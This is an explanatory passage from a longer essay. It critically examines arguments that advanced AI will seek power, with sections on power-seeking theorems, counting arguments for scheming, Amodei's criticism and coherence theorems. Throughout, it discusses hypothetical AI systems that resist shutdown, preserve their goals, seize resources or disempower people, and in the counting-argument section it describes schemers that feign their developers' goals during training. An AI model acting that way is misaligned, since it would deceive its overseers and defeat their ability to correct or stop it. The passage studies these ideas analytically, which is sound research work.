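The 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that it most naturally supports a different premise from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, namely that an AI whose goals would lead to human disempowerment will probably resist being switched off. This premise helps answer the objection that we could always switch the AI off, but it assumes that the AI has such goals, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

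A defender could reply that an AI that wants to stay on has reason to remove anyone who might switch it off, and to gather resources to protect itself. Turner and colleagues conjectured something like this but did not prove it. Thorstad answers that disempowering people might reduce the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent can value its options without valuing them above everything else. He also notes that "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, so an agent devoted to saving whales seeks it too.

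The objection works against anyone who cites the theorem alone. Resistance to shutdown would still be serious by itself, because people could no longer correct an AI whose goals were slightly wrong, but it is a different danger from an AI that sets out to take over.

In his next objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. An agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

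The robot at the junction shows the reversal. It could go to a shutdown station or to one of three rooms, and 75 percent of the orderings of its rewards favoured the rooms. If the station is replaced with Dreamland, a set of nine sheep-counting states in any of which the robot can stay indefinitely, 75 percent of the orderings favour Dreamland instead. This is because a robot that maximizes its average reward goes to whichever of the twelve states has the highest reward.

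This resembles Ofer's complaint that the count depends on how finely we divide up shutdown, but Turner's answer to Ofer doesn't help here. Turner said that the number of states is a fact about the agent and its environment, and Thorstad's example changes that number. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, counting states isn't a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad is very sympathetic to the second answer.

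Perhaps the best reply is that developers train systems to get things done in the world. A delivery robot can't deliver anything from Dreamland, however many sheep there are, so it has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. Dreamland is therefore useless as a safety measure, and the original worry remains. But this reply depends on knowing roughly what the robot wants, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

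Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 added, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values make some crime his best option, the same ratio as for the robot, but listing more crimes hasn't made him any more likely to commit one.

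A defender can say that the count is meant to describe our ignorance of what training has produced, not the agent's psychology. Krakovna and Kramar use it this way when they count only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Thorstad replies that a capable learner, trained in a reasonable if imperfect environment, doesn't end up with values at random.

That may be true, but his example is convincing mainly because we know a lot about how people acquire values. We know much less about how an advanced AI would acquire them, and it might fully understand the case against robbery without caring. The objection shows that the count can't provide the probability of bad values, but not that this probability is low.

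*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also objects that the theorems describe what would happen if nobody used any judgement in building an AI, when we want to know what will happen given the choices that people actually make.

The same paper discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that comes closer to the catastrophic claim. In it, the universe is divided into regions, and an AI moves resources between them to maximize its total utility over a fixed number of steps. Roughly, draining a region the AI is indifferent to doesn't lower its utility, and the AI prefers to drain it whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. People living in such a region could lose all the resources there. Thorstad classes this as a result about trade-offs between values, not about instrumental convergence. The model explains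 how indifference could lead to catastrophe, but it assumes the indifference.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

If nobody knows what an advanced AI will want, we can ask what it would do if its desires were random. Gallow does this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that they are sampled randomly from all possible desires, though he thinks it is reasonable to doubt both assumptions.

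Gallow gives each way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy Sia. We are uncertain about these numbers, and he assumes that the expected value is the same for every world, that each number is as likely to be a given distance above that value as below it, and that learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

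Gallow also makes the worlds detailed enough to include Sia's own choices. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she may dislike stopping to seize humanity's atoms, even if that would let her calculate more digits later.

With only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. So if she can only seize power or not seize it, random desires give no reason to expect one more than the other. With three or more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

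Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. To prove this, Gallow also assumes that each D(W) comes from the same bell curve. If P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of world W when Sia does A, then the spread of our uncertainty about A's expected utility is proportional to

√( Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W)² )

This is 1 if A leads to one world for certain, about 0.71 if A is a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.1 if A could lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds. The value of an act with many possible results is an average over worlds Sia likes and worlds she dislikes, so it is usually close to the middle. An act with one certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

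The effect is modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities for three options are 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that, with three options, each has at least a 25 percent chance, so none can exceed 50 percent.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. The three possible worlds are then one where she keeps her desires and gets a, one where she keeps them and gets b, and one where she changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that she keeps her desires in the best one. Whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals is disputed, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not.

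The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. For example, a game might offer Sia ten different prizes, one each day, and end when she takes one. There is a 90 percent chance that she prefers one of the later prizes to the first, so she will probably wait on day one.

Gallow shows that this doesn't amount to a desire to survive. In another game, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so if Sia commits to a whole plan at the start, she will probably play. Because her desires are random, she has no built-in aversion to death. She tends to prefer acts that may lead to more choices, even when those acts could also leave her with none.

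Gallow uses "bias" in a weak sense too. In a reply to critics, he explained that a bias toward a choice only makes it more likely than it would be if every option had the same chance. People asked for a number from one to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

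It isn't clear that the biases even point towards extermination. A plan to wipe out humanity depends on how people respond, so it may leave a lot to chance. Sia might also have fewer decisions to make in a world without people.

The weakest part of the model is probably the assumption that the agent's desires for different worlds are independent. As a critic pointed out online, we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably also value one with a million and one. Resources are useful largely because of patterns like this, since extra energy lets an agent make more of whatever it already values. By assuming these patterns away, Gallow makes any preference for resources hard to derive from his model.

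He would reply that putting the patterns back means assuming something about what the AI wants. That supports his main conclusion, that we need evidence about the desires of real AI systems and can't work out the danger by reasoning alone. But it also means his failure to find a bias towards resources is weak evidence that real systems would lack one.

### When is one option more powerful than another?

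The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of "lotteries", which assign a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility function is random, but he assumes less than Gallow about how it is random. He requires that swapping the utilities of two outcomes does not make a utility function more or less likely, that every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He does not require the utilities to be independent.

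Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, and one gives it more power. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These have to hold however the random utilities are distributed, as long as the three conditions are met. The result depends on what "more power" means:

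| Position A gives more power than position B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to choose A (strict) |
| A extends what B offers in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 (absolute) |
| A offers a relabelled copy of what B offers, and others | At least as likely to choose A (weak) |
| A extends a relabelled copy of what B offers in every direction | More likely to choose A (strict) |

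"Relabelled" means we may swap outcomes for one another before comparing the positions. The second row might describe an agent that gains enough money or energy to pursue any goal more effectively.

Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate the usual claims about survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so staying alive gives it at least as much power. In Gallow's model, dying and living idly are different worlds, and his agent Sia may care which one she is in, so she behaves differently. The two models therefore give different results about survival partly because Gallow's separates outcomes that Tarsney's treats as roughly the same. Neither approach is a mistake, and it is hard to choose between them without knowing what the AI cares about.

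Real choices rarely fit the table, because taking one path usually closes off something that another would have left open. One might hope for a single measure of power that ranks every pair of positions and still predicts what a random agent will choose. Tarsney proves that there isn't one. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- Veto: the agent removes one outcome, and each of the other three has probability 1/3.
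- Boost: the agent picks one outcome to have probability 1/2, and each of the other three has probability 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please assigns a value of 0 to one terrible outcome and 1 to all the others. An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to one wonderful outcome and 0 to all the others. Absolute power, in the last column, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

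| | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, so nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind is more common. But no agent can do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI's choice is therefore easier to predict if it has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power.

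How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on its alternatives. If failure means an outcome worth 0, the hard-to-please agent should give up the boost for any gamble with a better than 50 percent chance of absolute power. The easy-to-please agent can already get everything it wants from the veto, so it has no reason to gamble. Tarsney expects the concept of power to be relatively little help in predicting how AI systems will behave in a crowded world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking more is risky.

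Even absolute power need not disempower anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for something else, the others would defer. Each of them can therefore bring about any outcome without disempowering the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer, so the argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a premise about conflicting aims. Tarsney leaves open how likely such conflicts are and how hard alignment will be. He adds that exact probabilities may not matter much, because a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

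### Does "most" mean "likely"?

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions, but a forecast requires probabilities. The same step from "most" to "likely" appears in an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue others later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a "counting argument" for expecting this. According to this argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training as a means to that goal. More of the goals that lead to high reward therefore belong to schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

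Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that has learned the real pattern in its data has to give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorized its training examples can answer them in any way. There are far more ways to memorize, so by counting alone we would expect trained networks to fail on new questions, but they usually do well.

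One example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, and the number of functions that get those 992 pairs right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions are wrong about most of the other pairs, but the network still learns to add.

Training can reach bad solutions. By deliberately rewarding failure on new data, researchers have produced networks that are nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. In one experiment, a normally trained network reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data even though many nearby solutions scored below 53 percent. Training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data.

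Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did with the robot's ways of being shut down. If we count only two possibilities, that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a 50 percent chance.

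They also doubt that there are separate goals to count. The argument is most natural if an AI has a "goal slot" that training could fill with almost anything, while the rest of the system stays the same. They think training produces habits of behaviour, and that a goal is our summary of those habits.

Turner's theorems also rely on counting, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he agrees that the counting argument for scheming provides approximately zero evidence.

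Critics of the parody say that the people usually associated with counting arguments never meant to count functions. Some add that memorization was a real problem until researchers found ways to avoid it, and that nobody has yet shown a way to avoid scheming. The two cases also differ because a network that has memorized its examples fails when we test it on new ones, while a schemer would do well, since passing tests is part of its plan. We therefore can't infer from networks' success on new data how many of them are scheming.

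Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he prefers a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without some reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope consider this version just as bad, since one could have said the same about memorization. But it was reasonable to take memorization seriously before anyone had evidence on the question. The comparison with memorization refutes the claim that scheming is likely because most possible models are schemers, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, so the title of their post overstates their result.

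### Amodei's criticism

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader complaint in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. In the argument he describes, training on many tasks teaches an AI that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and the AI then applies that lesson to the world at humanity's expense. He says people who think this makes disaster inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy stories turn out to be wrong.

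He thinks one of the most important hidden assumptions is that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. In his account, models first learn a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these, and it can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. This is close to Thorstad's point about the bank, because an agent with many motives may see that power would be useful and still not pursue it.

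Amodei accepts a more moderate argument for the danger, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and some of those will be destructive, at first on a small scale and perhaps eventually for humanity as a whole. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else, or simply have a power-hungry personality. He calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

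His criticism is fair when applied to people who treat the argument as a proof. Yudkowsky has called human extinction the obvious result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. The criticism is less fair to more careful versions of the argument, since Bostrom hedged most of his claims and Carlsmith used a chain of premises to estimate the risk at about 5 percent. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the essay was good in many respects but objected, citing the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that it doesn't engage with the actual arguments.

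In an online discussion, another critic argued that Amodei had drawn the wrong lesson from today's models. The critic said that power-seeking is a useful concept in economics, biology and computer security, and that current AI systems may show little power-seeking because they aren't yet very powerful. The critic also argued that a system that never seeks power won't be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks. Even if someone did build a capable system that didn't seek power, the critic added, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

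A defender of Amodei replied that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the software gets written. People often do the same with clever arguments, agreeing with the logic and then not acting on it. The critic answered that it doesn't matter whether such agents are possible, because in open competition the ones that do whatever works will win. This answer relies on a prediction about which systems people will build and which will outcompete the others, rather than a claim about most goals or about what training tends to produce, and none of the theorems about power-seeking covers that prediction.

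## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Many arguments about power-seeking assume that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximizers. Tarsney's results, for example, depend on this assumption and would have little bearing on real systems if none came close to meeting it. The usual defence is that others could exploit any agent that didn't act like an expected-utility maximizer, and that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't let that happen.

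Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with an example from Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If they would pay a dollar for each move, a taxi driver could take them round all three cities and leave them where they started, three dollars poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

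More generally, a strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Coherence theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
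3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

People who use this argument often add that such agents will probably gather resources and resist shutdown. The philosopher Thornley argues that step 1 is false because no such theorem exists.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best-known theorem that people cite for step 1 comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, in the same sense as in Tarsney's model. Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and let X ≻ Y mean that it strictly prefers X. For a probability p, let pX + (1 − p)Z be the lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

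- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small, and none is so good that the agent would accept any risk for it.

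The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X and Y:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

The proof shows how to find the utilities when the list of outcomes is finite. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the example of a traveller who likes Paris best, then Rome, then a remote village. Paris gets a utility of 1 and the village 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Rome for certain and a 70 percent chance of Paris with a 30 percent chance of the village, then Rome gets 0.7. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of scale, so multiplying them all by 4 and adding 1 gives utilities that represent the same preferences.

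This is a representation result, meaning it gives a short description of an agent's preferences. Even with three destinations there are infinitely many lotteries, but if the traveller's preferences satisfy the axioms, three numbers are enough to work out the choice between any two lotteries. The theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or exploitation, and it gives no reason to think that an agent will satisfy the axioms.

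Thornley went through the other results that people had called coherence theorems and found that none of them establishes step 1 either.

| Result | What it proves | Why it doesn't establish step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem; the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
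| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences or losses |
| The complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects domination with expected utility. To get from there to step 1, we need a separate reason to think that a capable agent's preferences will be complete and transitive.

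### An agent that can't rank everything

An agent that has to choose will choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete. There are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile as soon as we add a dollar to it. Thornley contrasts indifference with what he calls a preferential gap. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg.

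No utility function can represent such a person's preferences. A utility function would have to assign the album the same utility as the egg, and also the same utility as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book on money pumps. If the agent has A+ and a trader offers to swap it for B, the agent might accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers to swap B for A, which the agent might also accept. Making both trades is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

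However, nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

Thornley proves that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Forbidding Y could go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

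Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four axioms. His argument for completeness therefore depends on the assumption that a rational agent won't follow a rule like Thornley's. One possible defence of this assumption is that an agent shouldn't care what it turned down earlier, because only the options still ahead can make a difference. This is a serious argument about rationality but much less convincing as a prediction about AI, because a machine can easily record the options it has refused. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms take completeness for granted, so they depend on the same assumption.

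### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing axioms himself. For transitivity, he would charge the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle, as the taxi driver did. For completeness, he would take any goods the agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction helped him finish a money pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He argued that these axioms and the complete class theorem together produce at least one coherence theorem, which refutes the claim in Thornley's title.

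Thornley answered that his rule blocks the swaps, and that the penny trades rule out only cycles. Transitivity requires more than that. An agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C, which breaks transitivity without creating a cycle. Another commenter tried to money-pump this agent by offering it A or C. If it took C, it would pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, ending with A minus two pennies. But an agent that knows about these offers in advance will take A at the start to avoid that loss.

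Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Without one, he said, Thornley might as well point out that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples, at least as many bananas, and more of one or the other. If this agent has 3 apples and 1 banana, it may swap them for 1 apple and 3 bananas, since it can't rank those baskets. Under Thornley's rule, it will then refuse 2 apples and 1 banana, because that is worse than its first basket. No series of trades can leave it with a basket worse than one it gave up, but no utility function represents its preferences.

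The example works, but it doesn't show that advanced AI would be like this. One critic thought that an agent with a single gap would hardly differ from an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave quite differently. He also accepted that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something very close to a maximizer. He was mainly arguing against the idea that, if they build something else, the threat of money pumps will probably turn it into a maximizer later.

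### Is the definition too strict?

Other readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Rohin Shah made up a small theorem to show this. Suppose we know how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can take it round a loop at a profit, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it would have to be paid to move from 3 back to 1. This theorem derives a kind of consistency from the absence of money pumps. Shah added that a summary in English always leaves out some of a theorem's assumptions, so leaving out completeness isn't necessarily an error.

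Thornley replied that Shah's theorem rules out cycles but doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Another critic preferred a looser definition, close to one of Yudkowsky's, under which a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent is consistent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley answered that theorems of this kind exist but don't support the conclusion that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. He said that theorems meeting the strict definition would support that conclusion, but that there aren't any.

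The critics' complaint about the title is reasonable, since many people would call the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem. But Thornley is right that the argument equivocates if it uses the loose definition to show that the theorems exist and the strict one to draw the conclusion. Shah agreed that no theorem meets the strict definition and that completeness is open to doubt. He thought that he and others had already made that criticism in other words.

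### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah had published a separate objection in 2018, which would apply even if every advanced AI satisfied all four axioms. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarizes it as follows. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system's behaviour can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed.

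The first premise sounds too strong, but the proof is very short. Let h be everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, and let a be its next action. Whatever the agent's policy is, define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. For example, a robot whose motors run on random numbers maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly the twitches it makes, including breaking down at the moment it breaks down. The robot would never gather resources or protect itself, even though we can describe it as an expected-utility maximizer.

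This works because the utility function ranges over whole histories. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets the "outcomes" be anything, including states of the world at one moment or whole histories. If they are whole histories, the taxi passenger may enjoy going round in circles. The three dollars then buy something the passenger wants, so the driver hasn't exploited the passenger.

Shah also suggests imagining a world without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what will happen. If the usual arguments for AI risk are good, they should still work there. But without probabilities, almost all that remains of the theorem is that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. It is very hard to see how that implies that AI will kill everyone.

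We therefore can't use the theorem to predict what an agent will do unless we also restrict what it cares about. One of Shah's critics replied that suitable restrictions are often easy to find. The bacterium *E. coli* has to find food without wasting energy, so we can use the theorems to make testable predictions about how it swims. Shah agreed that this works for particular systems, but he was objecting to the abstract argument that an AI will be dangerous merely because it is intelligent or coherent.

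Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, show how much difference a restriction makes. In their model, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent values only the state it is in at a fixed final time. They prove that some policies can't be optimal in this model unless every final state has the same value.

Suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in room 1, it ends there even though it could have reached the others. For this to be optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as rooms 2 and 3. The same reasoning applies if it starts in room 2 or 3, so all three rooms must be equally good. The robot therefore either has no preference about where it ends up or is failing to get what it wants. If its utility could depend on the whole history, it might instead like staying still.

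A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people switch between claiming that an agent can be represented as a utility maximizer, which is hard to dispute, and claiming that it maximizes something like control over resources, which is frightening but needs its own argument. The commenter asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be among the much smaller group of agents that fit the second claim.

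Defenders of the original argument answer that training provides the restriction. One of them pointed out that reinforcement learning usually grades an AI on later outcomes, so an AI that wasted effort by trading in circles would get low grades, and training would remove the habit. This is a good reply for systems that developers train to finish tasks. But as another participant noted, the argument then has two parts: a reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes, and an account of what happens if it does. Coherence theorems can help only with the second. The same participant strongly expected powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, and Shah also thinks that people will probably build goal-directed systems. Both base their views on how people build and train AI, not on a theorem.

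### Will anything push AI towards the axioms?

A system that breaks the axioms now might later satisfy them. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but finds some pressure towards coherence in systems that are already partly goal-directed. For example, a system with the goals of saving money and finishing its deliveries has a reason to drop a habit that interferes with both.

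This is plausible, but it assumes some goal-directedness at the start, and as Grace's later fruit example showed, the pressure need not lead smoothly to a maximizer. Ngo objected instead that the argument didn't explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer in a sense that doesn't apply to every agent.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument in most detail, breaking it into three premises:

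1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, there is a series of trades that would give an agent that breaks it a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: AI with roughly human abilities or better will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that such AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales finds that the first premise fails for continuity. Suppose an agent refuses to accept any risk, however small, of some disaster. It would pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the agent gets a little more safety for its money.

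A capable AI might have preferences like these. Bales imagines one that tries to reduce suffering and considers the suffering of infinitely many people to be infinitely bad. It's not clear that anyone could take advantage of this AI. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100, but the AI could reason that the swindler is probably lying and that it has better ways to use £100 in pursuit of infinite value.

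One response is to drop continuity, because mathematicians have models of preference that don't require it, and some of these don't require completeness either. But a model with fewer axioms may be less informative about what an AI will do. Bales also takes seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that it is one.

The case for Avoidance is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, keeping the most capable systems and discarding the rest. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should remove the weakness. Bales concludes that Avoidance fails too. An agent counts as exploitable if *some* possible series of trades would leave it worse off with nothing in return. A delivery robot could be exploitable because of strange offers that nobody will ever make, and fixing the problem might cost more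 than the few pennies at risk. Developers have a strong reason to prevent expensive mistakes that actually happen, but preventing these is a weaker requirement than satisfying four axioms in every possible situation.

The claim that advanced AI will maximize expected utility may also be uninformative if the utility function can be anything, as Shah's robot shows. Bales suggests that working out what sort of goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop matters more, at least sometimes, than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

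### A machine-checked proof of the utility theorem

Li, a researcher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, has written a proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof shows that if the axioms hold, a utility function exists and is unique up to scale. Li claims much more for the work, including that it provides a "rigorous foundation for AI alignment" with mathematical guarantees.

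The dispute about AI is over whether an AI's preferences will satisfy the axioms and what its utility function will be if they do, not whether the axioms imply the conclusion. Li's proof assumes the axioms and holds for every possible utility function, so it applies equally to an agent that wants people to flourish and one that wants them all dead.

To connect the theorem with alignment, Li writes a definition of aligned AI preferences in Lean. Besides the four axioms, it includes a safety constraint. If a lottery p has any chance of a catastrophic outcome, there must be some lottery q such that:

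q ≽ p

This constraint excludes nothing, because ≽ means "at least as good as" and every lottery is at least as good as itself, so we can always choose q to be p. Li says the constraint ensures that the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophe, but an AI whose favourite outcome was human extinction would satisfy it. Replacing ≽ with ≻ would exclude that AI but still allow one that ranked extinction second out of a million outcomes.

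The definition also includes a deference principle. Li explains that the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to every option that they consider worse than q. The printed code reverses the condition, so that it holds if people prefer q to every option that they consider worse than p. Let p be a plague and q a cure. People who prefer the cure to the plague also prefer it to anything they consider worse than the plague, so the condition holds. The code then requires the AI to rank the plague at least as high as the cure. Lean can't detect this mistake because it checks the code, not whether the code matches the English explanation.

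Li also reports a proof that models of human preferences learned from data will satisfy rationality axioms if the data meet certain conditions. But in the printed code, the main statement of this kind begins with the keyword "axiom", so Lean accepts it without a proof. One condition is that the data cover enough of people's preferences, but the code checks only for at least one comparison. The function that should calculate an agent's utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. A comment next to it lists results such as 0.85 for Apple's shares, which the placeholder couldn't have produced.

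Li's explanation of the theorem contains a harmless arithmetic error. Li illustrates the change of scale by multiplying the traveller's utilities by 4 and adding 1, but gets 3.5 for Rome instead of 3.8. The theorem about changing scales is still correct.

Li or someone else could fix all of these problems and produce a better definition of an aligned AI, but a definition doesn't show that any AI meets it. The bridge premise would be that a particular trained system has the preferences the definition describes, and someone would have to study that system to support the premise.

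## The argument that advanced agents will take control of their reward

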